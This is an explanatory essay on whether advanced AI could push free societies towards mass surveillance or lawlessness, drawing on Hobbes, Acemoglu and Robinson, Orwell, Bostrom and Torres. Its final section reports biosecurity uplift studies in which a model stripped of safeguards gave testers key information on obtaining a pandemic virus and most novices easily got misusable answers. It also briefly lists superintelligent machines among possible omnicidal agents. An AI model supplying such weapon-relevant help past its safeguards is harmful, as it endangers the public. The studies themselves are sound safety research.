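# Widely available weapons, state surveillance and the future of liberal institutions under advanced AI

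## What do liberal institutions depend on?

Liberal institutions are the arrangements that together limit what rulers may do: independent courts, elections, separated powers, a free press and protected rights. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry that advanced AI could undo these institutions by giving a handful of people the power to do harm that once took a state, and by giving states the power to watch everyone. Some of them think the spread of destructive power would drive free countries to adopt mass surveillance, which is the worry behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Judging these worries requires some idea of what liberal institutions depend on.

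Under the rule of law, independent courts apply public, general rules that bind citizens and officials alike and are actually enforced. A country can lose the rule of law if ministers can ignore the courts, since the law then binds only the weak, or if gangs can ignore them, since the law then goes mostly unenforced.

Liberal institutions are fairly recent. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) dates the modern idea of liberal democracy to sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Europe, where the printing press made central record-keeping easier and a growing merchant class wanted contracts enforced. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 limited the monarch's power, and the United States Constitution later added checks and balances and a Bill of Rights. The paper credits free institutions, including competitive markets and secure property, with a good deal of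 the world's prosperity and innovation. But it doesn't treat these institutions as self-sustaining. It describes them as a "meta-stable" equilibrium, which can survive small shocks but not a large enough one.

### The bargain over force

The classic account of why people accept a state comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *The Leviathan*, he argues that people are roughly equal because, although they differ in strength, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest" by secret plotting or by joining with others, so nobody is safe. Two people who want the same thing become enemies, and since each knows that the other might strike, each does best to strike first. Hobbes calls this condition war even when no one is fighting, because the known willingness to fight is enough to stop people from farming, building or trading. There is also no justice in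 this condition, because there is no law without a common power.

Hobbes argues that promises alone can't get people out of the state of nature, because everyone would keep them only while it was safe to do so. A small alliance isn't enough either, because a few extra men on the other side could defeat it, and that invites attack. He proposes instead a covenant in which each person gives up the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that everybody else does the same. The sovereign then has enough strength to frighten people into peace at home and defend them against enemies abroad. The subjects make this covenant with one another, and the sovereign promises nothing. The covenant therefore establishes order but leaves open how anyone would restrain the ruler afterwards.

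The German sociologist Max Weber (1919) used the same idea in *Politics as a Vocation* to define a state as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state permits, as when the law allows self-defence. An ordinary burglary doesn't break the monopoly, since hardly anyone thinks the burglar had a right to break in. But the claim must succeed, so a government that cannot stop private armies does not have a monopoly.

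Weber also named three reasons people obey: tradition, a leader's personal charisma, and legality, the belief that rules are valid because they were made properly. Liberal institutions depend on legality, and that belief is hard to sustain if the state stops protecting people or officials stop following the rules themselves.

### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson put both failures on one diagram, with the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical axis. In *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, a talk at the World Bank, they define the state as both the institutions and the elites who control them, and society as everyone else. Society's power comes from norms against hierarchy and from people's ability to mobilise. For them, liberty starts with freedom from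 violence, intimidation and living at another person's mercy.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "absent Leviathan" for cases where society is strong and the state is weak. Robinson gave Yemen and Lebanon as examples in an interview with the writer Nick Spencer. Such societies can exist without constant fighting. The Tiv of Nigeria kept a kind of order without a state, partly by using witchcraft accusations to reduce the power of any man who had gathered too much. Acemoglu and Robinson call this sort of arrangement a "cage of norms" because it limits violence but places tight social restrictions on what people may do.

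A despotic Leviathan is the opposite case, a state too strong for society to check. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is China, where they trace the pattern back to Shang Yang, an adviser to the ancient Qin state, who taught that "when the people are weak, the state is strong". The corridor lies between these two cases. It contains the "shackled Leviathan", a state strong enough to protect people from each other but held to account by a strong society. Acemoglu doubts that constitutional design alone can maintain this balance. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, he attributes liberty to the "messy process" of people mobilising to defend it.

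Why do both sides keep pushing? Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, model the matter as a contest. Let *s* be the capacity of the state, which an elite controls, and *x* the capacity of society to organise itself, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sides fight over the country's income and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if *s* ≥ *x* + σ, where σ is a random number standing for luck. Society's chance of winning is then H(*x* − *s*), where H is the cumulative distribution of σ. One more unit of capacity improves that chance by the slope of H, written h(*x* − *s*), and the model assumes that this slope is steepest when the two sides are level. Capacity also wears away over time, so each side has to invest just to stay where it is. Away from the extremes, society picks the level of investment *i* at which

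h(*x* − *s*) = c′(*i*) + max(γ − *x*, 0)

The left side is the gain from a little more capacity. On the right, c′(*i*) is the ordinary cost of building it, and the last term is an extra cost that applies below a threshold γ. This term is there because the first tax office or the first national association is the hardest to set up. The elite faces the same equation with *x* and *s* swapped.

When state and society have similar capacity, a little more could decide the fight, so both invest heavily and grow. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. When one side is far ahead, more capacity barely changes the odds, so both invest less. The weaker side then drops below the threshold, where rebuilding is harder, and eventually loses all its capacity. The model settles into one of three outcomes: both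 sides have full capacity, only the state has capacity, or only society does. Oddly, the strongest states are those inside the corridor, because a despot without a rival has little reason to build more capacity.

The model's three-way split depends on the assumption that the two sides are short-sighted. If both care enough about the future, the balanced outcome is the only stable one. Short-sightedness is a reasonable assumption about politics, but the danger of falling out of the corridor depends on it.

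The two authors take their evidence from early modern Europe, where the pressure of war affected three places differently. The Swiss cantons, under threat from the Habsburgs, banded together and kept their assemblies. In Brandenburg-Prussia, the ruler Frederick William wanted a better army after the Thirty Years War. In 1653 the Estates, which represented his subjects, granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and the right to collect the money himself. Soon he was taxing without their consent. In Montenegro, long wars with the Ottomans never produced much of a state. Clans revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, and a clansman killed him in 1860.

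Acemoglu and Robinson picked the cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases are a weak test of it, even though they fit well. The numbers are also rough. They estimate that Switzerland collected about 10% of national income in tax in 1860, against 5% in Prussia, which would support the claim that shackled states are stronger. But they found no figures for cantonal taxes at the time, so they estimated them from the much later split between local and federal taxes.

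The most important result for AI is that the same push has different effects depending on where a society starts. New military technology that strengthens the state could lift a nearly stateless society into the corridor but tip a balanced one into despotism. Technology can also strengthen society against the state. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work helped democracy by making mass protest easier to organise and costlier to put down, and they note that observers have credited the internet with a similar role in the Arab Spring.

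Acemoglu and Robinson think a state can grow stronger without ending liberty if society grows stronger alongside it, though they concede that this is "easier said than done". Their example is Sweden, where workers and farmers formed a coalition in the 1930s that expanded the government and kept control of it. They think the economist Friedrich Hayek was mistaken to fear that the British welfare state, which grew out of the Beveridge Report of 1942, would lead towards serfdom.

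### Two ways out of the corridor

Bullock and colleagues apply this framework to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They argue that AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side.

AGI could push states towards despotism. It would make it far cheaper to monitor people, which raises the questions of legibility (how far a state can see and record what people do) and perfect enforcement. Bullock and colleagues expect software to take over many decisions that officials now make, and they warn that very few people could end up in control. Weber observed that every ruler needs a staff and has to secure its loyalty with pay and honour. If software does most of the staff's work, the ruler needs the loyalty of fewer people, and fewer people can refuse an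 order.

The absent side involves non-state actors, people or groups who act without a government's authority, such as a lone attacker, a sect, a gang or a company. Bullock and colleagues argue that if AGI spreads faster among these actors than within government, the state could lose both its legitimacy and its ability to govern. They mention attackers who use AI to undermine elections or coordinate insurgencies. In a piece for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Bullock compares liberal democracy to a highwire act in which each big technology is a gust of wind and AGI could be a hurricane.

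This argument rests on a framework and some history, and includes no estimate of which exit is likelier. Much depends on who gets the new capabilities first and how quickly everyone else catches up. The two dangers could also occur together, if a state watches its citizens closely and still fails to protect them.

Alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, would not remove either danger. Many people who worry about AI consider alignment the central problem. Bullock and colleagues take it seriously, but they point out that the people in charge of a well-aligned AGI could still use it to destroy freedom.

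### Cheap weapons and dear ones

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay published in the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945, that the tools of force shape the form of government. He proposed that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, though he allowed for exceptions. By this rule, tanks, battleships and bombers are tyrannical weapons, while muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades are democratic ones.

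Orwell's best example is the musket. In the flintlock era it worked fairly well and could be made almost anywhere. Orwell thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, he wrote, every advance in weapons favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the poor one. He counted five states that could wage large-scale war in 1939 and three in 1945.

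Orwell thought the atomic bomb would continue the trend towards greater state power. Before the facts came out, it was rumoured that some "lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might soon be able to blow up civilisation. Had that been true, he thought, the state would have lost much of its power over the individual. But the bomb required an enormous industrial effort, so he expected it to entrench the rule of two or three super-states.

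AI doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Training the most advanced systems is expensive, which by Orwell's rule should favour the strong, but running a finished model can be cheap. AI is also dual-use, meaning it can serve good or harmful ends, so a government cannot simply ban it as it might ban a private bomb. Bullock and colleagues suggest that public safety may call for limits on who can use the most powerful AI tools for coordinating people, much as rules already restrict access to parts of advanced biotechnology.

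A deeper problem with the rule is that Orwell's democratic weapons were weak as well as cheap. Defying a government with muskets took thousands of people, who first had to agree on something. This capacity to act together is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson mean by the power of society. Someone with a weapon that let one person kill thousands would need nobody else's agreement, and could use it against neighbours as easily as against a tyrant. Such a weapon would bring back the condition Hobbes described, in which the weakest man can kill the strongest, but on a much larger scale.

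Orwell left open whether a cheap atomic bomb would favour freedom. If the bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he wrote, it might have thrown the world back into barbarism, or it might have ended the centralised police state. He did not consider that a government facing such a bomb might build a police state to find whoever was making one.

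## Why might cheap means of mass harm push free states towards mass surveillance?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered a case much like Orwell's cheap atomic bomb and concluded that a civilisation in that position might survive only by watching everyone all the time. Émile P. Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks then publishing as Phil Torres, worried that the weapons that create the demand for surveillance could also leave states too weak to enforce their laws.

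### An atomic bomb anyone could make

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most of the balls people have drawn so far are white (beneficial), and some are grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, since its technology policy hasn't been especially careful. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

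His example is an alternative nuclear history. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stay quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why until some of them worked it out. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs.

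Bostrom expects that people would then have destroyed many cities, some for revenge or ransom and some just to see what would happen. In his optimistic scenario, the authorities would have punished possession of the forbidden materials harshly, perhaps with execution on the spot, and enforced the ban with paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. In his pessimistic scenario, law and order would have collapsed and factions would have fought civil wars with nuclear weapons.

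The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of the world, and he defines it by three features:

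- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

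"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and world GDP fell by about 15% at most in the Great Depression. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction, at a level of harm so bad that people who distrust surveillance or world government might reasonably accept them to prevent it.

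The easy bomb is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. The harder such a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could release, from a single point, a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

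He describes other vulnerabilities that domestic surveillance would do little to reduce. New weapons might give an advantage to whichever state struck first, and a government that watches everything its citizens do can still start a war. Millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming, where the hard part is getting states to agree on rules. Or scientists might cause a disaster by accident, with no plotter to catch.

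### The argument in steps

Neither writer sets the argument out as a numbered list, but a reconstruction might run as follows:

1. If technological development continues, some technology will eventually let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with little skill or money and with materials that are easy to get.
2. In a large population, some people would use it for that purpose, whatever the penalty.
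3. Secrecy, controls on materials, deterrence and attempts to change people's motives would not stop all of them.
4. Preventive policing, which means stopping a crime while someone is still preparing it, could stop nearly all of them. But the police can't know in advance who they are, so the state would have to watch everyone.
5. A free state in this position must therefore adopt mass surveillance or face devastation.
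6. The spread of these weapons also weakens the state's ability to enforce the law.
7. A free state may therefore give up its liberties and still fail to protect its people.

The first five steps come from Bostrom, who asserts them only conditionally. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The last two steps come from Torres.

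The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already made parts of this argument. They argued that it is easier to harm people than to help them, and that science increasingly lets small groups harm millions. John Harris (2011) summarises their view in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*: even a tiny immoral fraction of a huge population guarantees that somebody will want to cause such harm.

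The philosopher Michael Huemer reached a similar conclusion although he is a libertarian. In his blog post *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) calls this one of the few arguments against liberty that he finds hard to answer. He observes that technologies tend to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can misuse almost all of them. If those trends continue for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply. He lists targeted restrictions, defensive technology and the end of privacy as possible responses, doubts that either of the first two will work, and asks readers to suggest a better one.

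This extrapolation could fail. One of Huemer's readers replied that the damage a single attacker can do might grow no faster than civilisation. A prehistoric killer could murder a few members of a small tribe, while a modern terrorist can kill thousands, but out of billions. Huemer agreed that a civilisation spread over several planets would be hard to wipe out, but he thinks weapons able to kill everyone on one planet are much closer than permanent settlements on another.

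The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor itself. His *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that inventions don't arrive at random, since engineers build each technology out of earlier ones through testing and improvement. Researchers could therefore map which technologies lead to which, and find the black balls before anyone draws them. Bostrom partly agrees. He allows that the balls might have textures that give some clue to their colour, and he favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. A map would help with dangers that follow visibly from known work, but it would help less with an easy method of destruction that nobody expected, which is what the easy bomb was supposed to illustrate.

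### Why milder remedies might fall short

Bostrom is looking for a remedy that would work whatever technology is invented. He argues that none of the usual precautions would, though he doesn't think they are useless.

Secrecy can delay the spread of an idea, but it can't stop others from discovering it independently. Controls on materials work when a weapon needs something rare, such as enriched uranium, but not when the ingredients are already widely available. Giving up technological development altogether might work in principle, but he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

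Deterrence fails against people who don't care what happens to them. In *Liberty and Armageddon*, a chapter of his 2004 book *The Lesser Evil*, Michael Ignatieff argued that terrorists who fight for a particular people can usually be deterred, because retaliation would fall on the population they claim to represent. He was more worried about isolated individuals with nothing to lose, cults led by "charismatic psychopaths", and al-Qaeda, which showed no sign of being held back by what Afghans would suffer after September 11.

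Another option is to change what people want. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, proposed using genetic and other biological means to make people more moral, because they thought traditional moral education probably wouldn't be enough. Bostrom replies that for some weapons the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to use them, would have to shrink to zero. He estimates that halving it might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%.

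That figure is low because it assumes great uncertainty about how destructive a future black ball would be. Bostrom suggests that a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people might be about equally likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is uncertain in the same way. Suppose it could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers reduces that number by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step. The range has three steps, so this averts devastation in about 0.3 ÷ 3 = 10% of cases. With a millionfold range there are six steps, and the figure drops to 5%.

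So the estimate reflects ignorance about future weapons. It would be much too low if the most likely danger were a bomb that destroys one city, since devastation would then take hundreds of attackers and halving their number could matter a great deal. Bostrom also makes an exception for the early years of a dangerous technology. If only specialists in certain laboratories can use it at first, screening the people who work there more closely could noticeably reduce the risk and gain some time.

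### The High-tech Panopticon

Preventive policing is the remaining option, and Bostrom illustrates how far it could go with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing with their hands and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

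People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI systems and human overseers both check the officers for abuse. Encryption would not keep messages private, because the cameras would see what people type and read. Bostrom thought falling prices might soon make the system affordable.

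Bostrom describes two ways a free country might come to accept mass surveillance. It might spread gradually, as each new kind of monitoring proves convenient, or a visible threat might frighten governments into introducing it quickly. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such warnings, he thinks, the political will may never appear. This is a guess about public opinion, although Ignatieff had earlier made a similar one. He feared that repeated attacks with weapons of mass destruction would leave people living in a permanent security state, with sealed borders, constant identity checks and detention camps.

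States may not have time to wait for the public to change its mind, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since anyone who later gained control of the system could switch it on.

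Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. Its weight depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he offers no verdict on the overall balance. Readers often take his argument for a call to introduce mass surveillance. When he gave a talk on the subject in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* ran a report headlined "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor", which also quoted him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

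Bostrom suggests starting with much more modest measures. They include background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and stricter rules on whom biotech suppliers may sell to. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people don't need to own the machines that make it.

Bostrom doesn't recommend the Panopticon, but his paper can fairly be read as a case for preparing to build something like it. He warns that partial measures cover only some scenarios and might be temporary. He also thinks that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for a general ability to stop Type-1 threats. If one person could use a disease to kill billions, he argues, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be like a failed state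 that shelters pirates.

### Torres's dilemma

*Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019) starts from the same spread of weapons. Some scholars had proposed that states respond by becoming a little "less liberal" and monitoring their citizens on a large scale. Torres objects that when non-state actors gain offensive capability, the state also becomes less able to enforce the rule of law, so restricting citizens' freedom might bring little security. Torres sees rule by a friendly superintelligence as the only plausible way out.

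Torres explains the second half of the dilemma more fully in *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), an essay in the science magazine Nautilus. Torres likens the state in Hobbes's bargain to a referee, and argues that it can't do that job if anyone anywhere can attack anyone else. One example is a man in California who used malware to spy on women and teenage girls and blackmail them. The FBI caught him and he went to prison for six years. If he had lived in a country unwilling or unable to prosecute him, he might have got away with it.

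The political scientist Daniel Deudney uses the word "omniviolence" for a world in which very few killers can kill very many people. In the Nautilus essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes three attackers who drive trucks towards New York with about 10 million tiny drones, each carrying enough explosive to kill one person. If a tenth of the drones found a target, they would kill a million people. Russell argues that such an attack would need only a few programmers, whereas guns need soldiers to fire them.

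Torres's objection is strongest for foreign attackers, because a state can put tags on its own citizens but not on other countries' citizens. Bostrom answers that global governance would have to force every state to police its own territory. This makes the remedy more demanding, since a free country would need surveillance at home and some power able to impose it abroad.

It is less clear whether the dilemma is inescapable. A working Panopticon would restore the enforcement that the new weapons had taken away, so timing matters a great deal. A state that built its system while it was still strong might stay strong, but if it waited until attacks were common, it might no longer be able to build one. In Nautilus, Torres doesn't call surveillance hopeless and allows that it may be better than repeated global catastrophes. Torres also concedes that defensive technology might stay ahead of offensive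 technology, in which case neither half of the dilemma would arise.

### The doomsday-button calculation

Disaster could become likely even if surprisingly few people had access to such a weapon. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a hypothetical planet of 10 billion people where only 500 have access to a "doomsday button" that would cause total destruction. Each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident.

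The chance that one particular person doesn't press the button in a decade is 0.99. If the 500 people behave independently, the chance that none of them presses it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 99%. In general, with *n* people who each have a probability *p*, the chance of disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the number of presses one would expect if the world could survive them. In the original example that number is 5. Smaller inputs change the answer a lot:

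| People with a button | Chance that each presses it in a decade | Chance of disaster in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 5% |

If each person has a 1% chance of pressing the button, 69 people are enough to make disaster more likely than not. Low risks also build up over time, so the 5% in the bottom row becomes about 39% over a century if nothing changes. To keep the risk from 500 people below 1% a decade, each could have no more than about a one in 50,000 chance of pressing the button.

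The 99% risk also depends on the 500 people acting independently. If they worked in 50 teams of ten, and each team always acted as one, the risk would fall to 39%. If all 500 acted as one, it would be 1%. Correlation can also come from a shared cause. Suppose there is an even chance that a common safety device works perfectly, and that without it each person has a 2% chance of pressing the button. The average is still 1% per person, but the risk of disaster is about 50%, because the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the device works.

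The calculation shows that limiting access to a tiny share of humanity (here 0.000005%) does not in itself provide safety. It can't show how much danger the world is in, because the 1% figure is an illustrative assumption. Torres is writing about accidents, so the example works even if nobody wants to destroy anything.

Accidents with dangerous germs happen. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) mentions that a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. But accidents are a weak argument for surveillance, because they involve no plot for the police to intercept. Monitoring might catch careless work, but better training, better equipment and fewer people with access would deal with it more directly.

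### Who would press it on purpose?

The case for preventive policing depends on there being people who would deliberately cause mass destruction, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He cites no survey for this, but argues that people are so varied that some small fraction will choose any act, however reckless or immoral. Huemer similarly argues that evolution and upbringing both push people away from murder and suicide, which makes these acts rare, but not rare enough if everyone alive could destroy the world.

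Torres examined in more detail who might want human extinction and found fewer candidates than one might expect. Such a person would have to be willing to die and also want everyone else dead. That excludes most states and most political terrorists, who need living people to rule or liberate. Torres's typology has five categories: superintelligent machines, individuals with private grievances, radical environmentalists, religious terrorists and rogue states.

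Torres finds individuals with private grievances especially worrying because they may be the most numerous kind. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 built 99 improvised explosive devices and killed 13 people. Their propane bombs, which failed to explode, could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks the teenagers would have pressed a doomsday button. This is plausible, but nobody can check it, and their hatred of their school may not have extended to all of humanity.

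Writers on this subject most often cite the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which taught that only people with great karma or the sect's protection would survive a coming third world war. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and sickening up to 5,000. Torres describes the attack as an attempt to set off the apocalypse. According to Bostrom, both Aum and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

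Aum is good evidence that an organised group can want a catastrophe on that scale, but also that such a group can fall far short of causing one. The sect hoped to start a world war and killed 12 people. Its members also expected to survive. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult wanted to leave the Earth, and 39 of them killed themselves in 1997 without attacking anybody else. Torres found no notable group that had wanted both to die and to kill everyone.

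But Bostrom's threshold also covers people who don't want extinction, such as someone who hopes to kill a sixth of humanity or wreck the world economy for a generation. The later typology in Torres (2023), *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, fits that threshold better because it sorts people by what they are trying to achieve: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, triggering an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. Aum belongs in the apocalyptic war group. Torres also suggests combining this approach with the scholar Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which focuses on who would bear the most responsibility for a catastrophe and so could include people who aren't terrorists.

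Critics reply that the dangerous people are too few and too inept to justify watching everyone. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, distinguishes between people who use violence as a means to some goal and people who want a catastrophe for its own sake. A government can sometimes bargain with the first group. The second is much smaller, so Brewer expects its members to be less competent and less well connected. Brewer also observes that terrible acts already look possible and some people want to commit them, yet they keep not happening. This suggests that mass destruction is harder than it looks, that the people who want it are less able than others fear, or that existing precautions work better than people think.

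Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* supports part of this. It says that few terrorists want to wipe out humankind, and finds that every way they could do it requires several rare circumstances to coincide.

These are good reasons to think the present danger is small, but they are weaker as an answer to the hypothesis, which concerns a future weapon that requires hardly any competence. The reassuring record comes from a time when the most destructive weapons were hard to make, and attackers' incompetence protects people only while that remains true. The objection therefore bears on whether such a weapon will ever exist, and on how far AI is already reducing the skill attackers need.

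### Can the apocalyptic residual shrink or grow?

Ćirković instead objects that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. Experience turns people into would-be destroyers, and he thinks totalitarianism is one important cause. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a Chinese astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

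If Ćirković is right, surveillance could create some of the danger it is meant to prevent, because creeping state control would radicalise more people and the larger threat would then seem to justify more control. He recommends limiting the spread of totalitarian movements and drawing people out of them, and he expects this to be easier with those who became radical by opposing tyranny. He accepts that the number of dangerous people won't fall to zero. However, his main illustration is a work of fiction, and he doesn't estimate how many real people have been radicalised this way.

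Bostrom's figures weaken this objection. If halving the number of willing attackers lowers the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount. A supporter of surveillance could therefore admit that it makes some people more dangerous and still claim that it is worth it, provided it catches nearly all of them. The number of recruits matters far more for weapons that take many attackers to devastate civilisation, so Ćirković's warning is stronger in those cases.

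The number could also rise for reasons unrelated to surveillance. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI may disrupt labour markets and other parts of society, creating the conditions in which political violence has historically begun. It also argues that most research on AI and terrorism treats AI only as a tool for attackers or the police. However, most political violence has limited aims, so more angry people need not mean more people who want to bring down civilisation.

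## How far has AI already given small groups the means of serious attack?

Real weapons of mass harm still take considerable skill to make, unlike the weapon in Bostrom's story, which took almost none. AI changes that only as far as it helps with the steps of an attack. An attacker has to want to attack, know how, have the practical skill, get the materials, produce a working weapon and deliver it to the victims. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of intent and money but still fell far short on production and delivery.

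To succeed, a beginner must both work out a correct plan and carry it out, so the chances of completing each step multiply. Suppose a beginner has a 10% chance of working out a correct plan and, with a correct plan, a 5% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Perfect planning advice would raise it to 5%, but better planning could not raise it any further. A model can therefore answer exam questions very well and still leave most beginners unable to carry out the plan.

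The danger also depends on whom AI helps. Helping beginners increases the number of people who could attack, which is the *n* in Torres's doomsday-button calculation, while helping experts adds few people to that number but may let the experts do more damage.

### Biology on paper

Early worries that chatbots could help people make biological weapons rested on rather weak evidence. To study whether freely downloadable models could help more people get hold of deadly viruses, Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked people at a hackathon to pose as attackers trying to obtain the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. They used Llama 2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The ordinary version mostly refused to help, but a version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nobody tried the task with a search engine alone, so the exercise couldn't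 show that the model helped more than a search engine would have.

Early studies that compared people working with and without AI found little difference. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, and that advantage was not statistically significant. It also describes a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with AI and without it.

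Models then improved quickly. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 beginners eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Those who could use several leading models were 4.16 times more accurate than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four sets the experts had attempted.

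The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, probably because many participants didn't ask the right questions or recognise the best answers. Safeguards didn't slow participants down much, since 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information that someone could misuse.

### Biology in the laboratory

The largest test of whether such help works in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 people with minimal laboratory experience to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off, and 76 others to use only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks without a teacher. They used a harmless virus for tasks that together resemble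 making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no benefit from AI but doesn't rule one out, because the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

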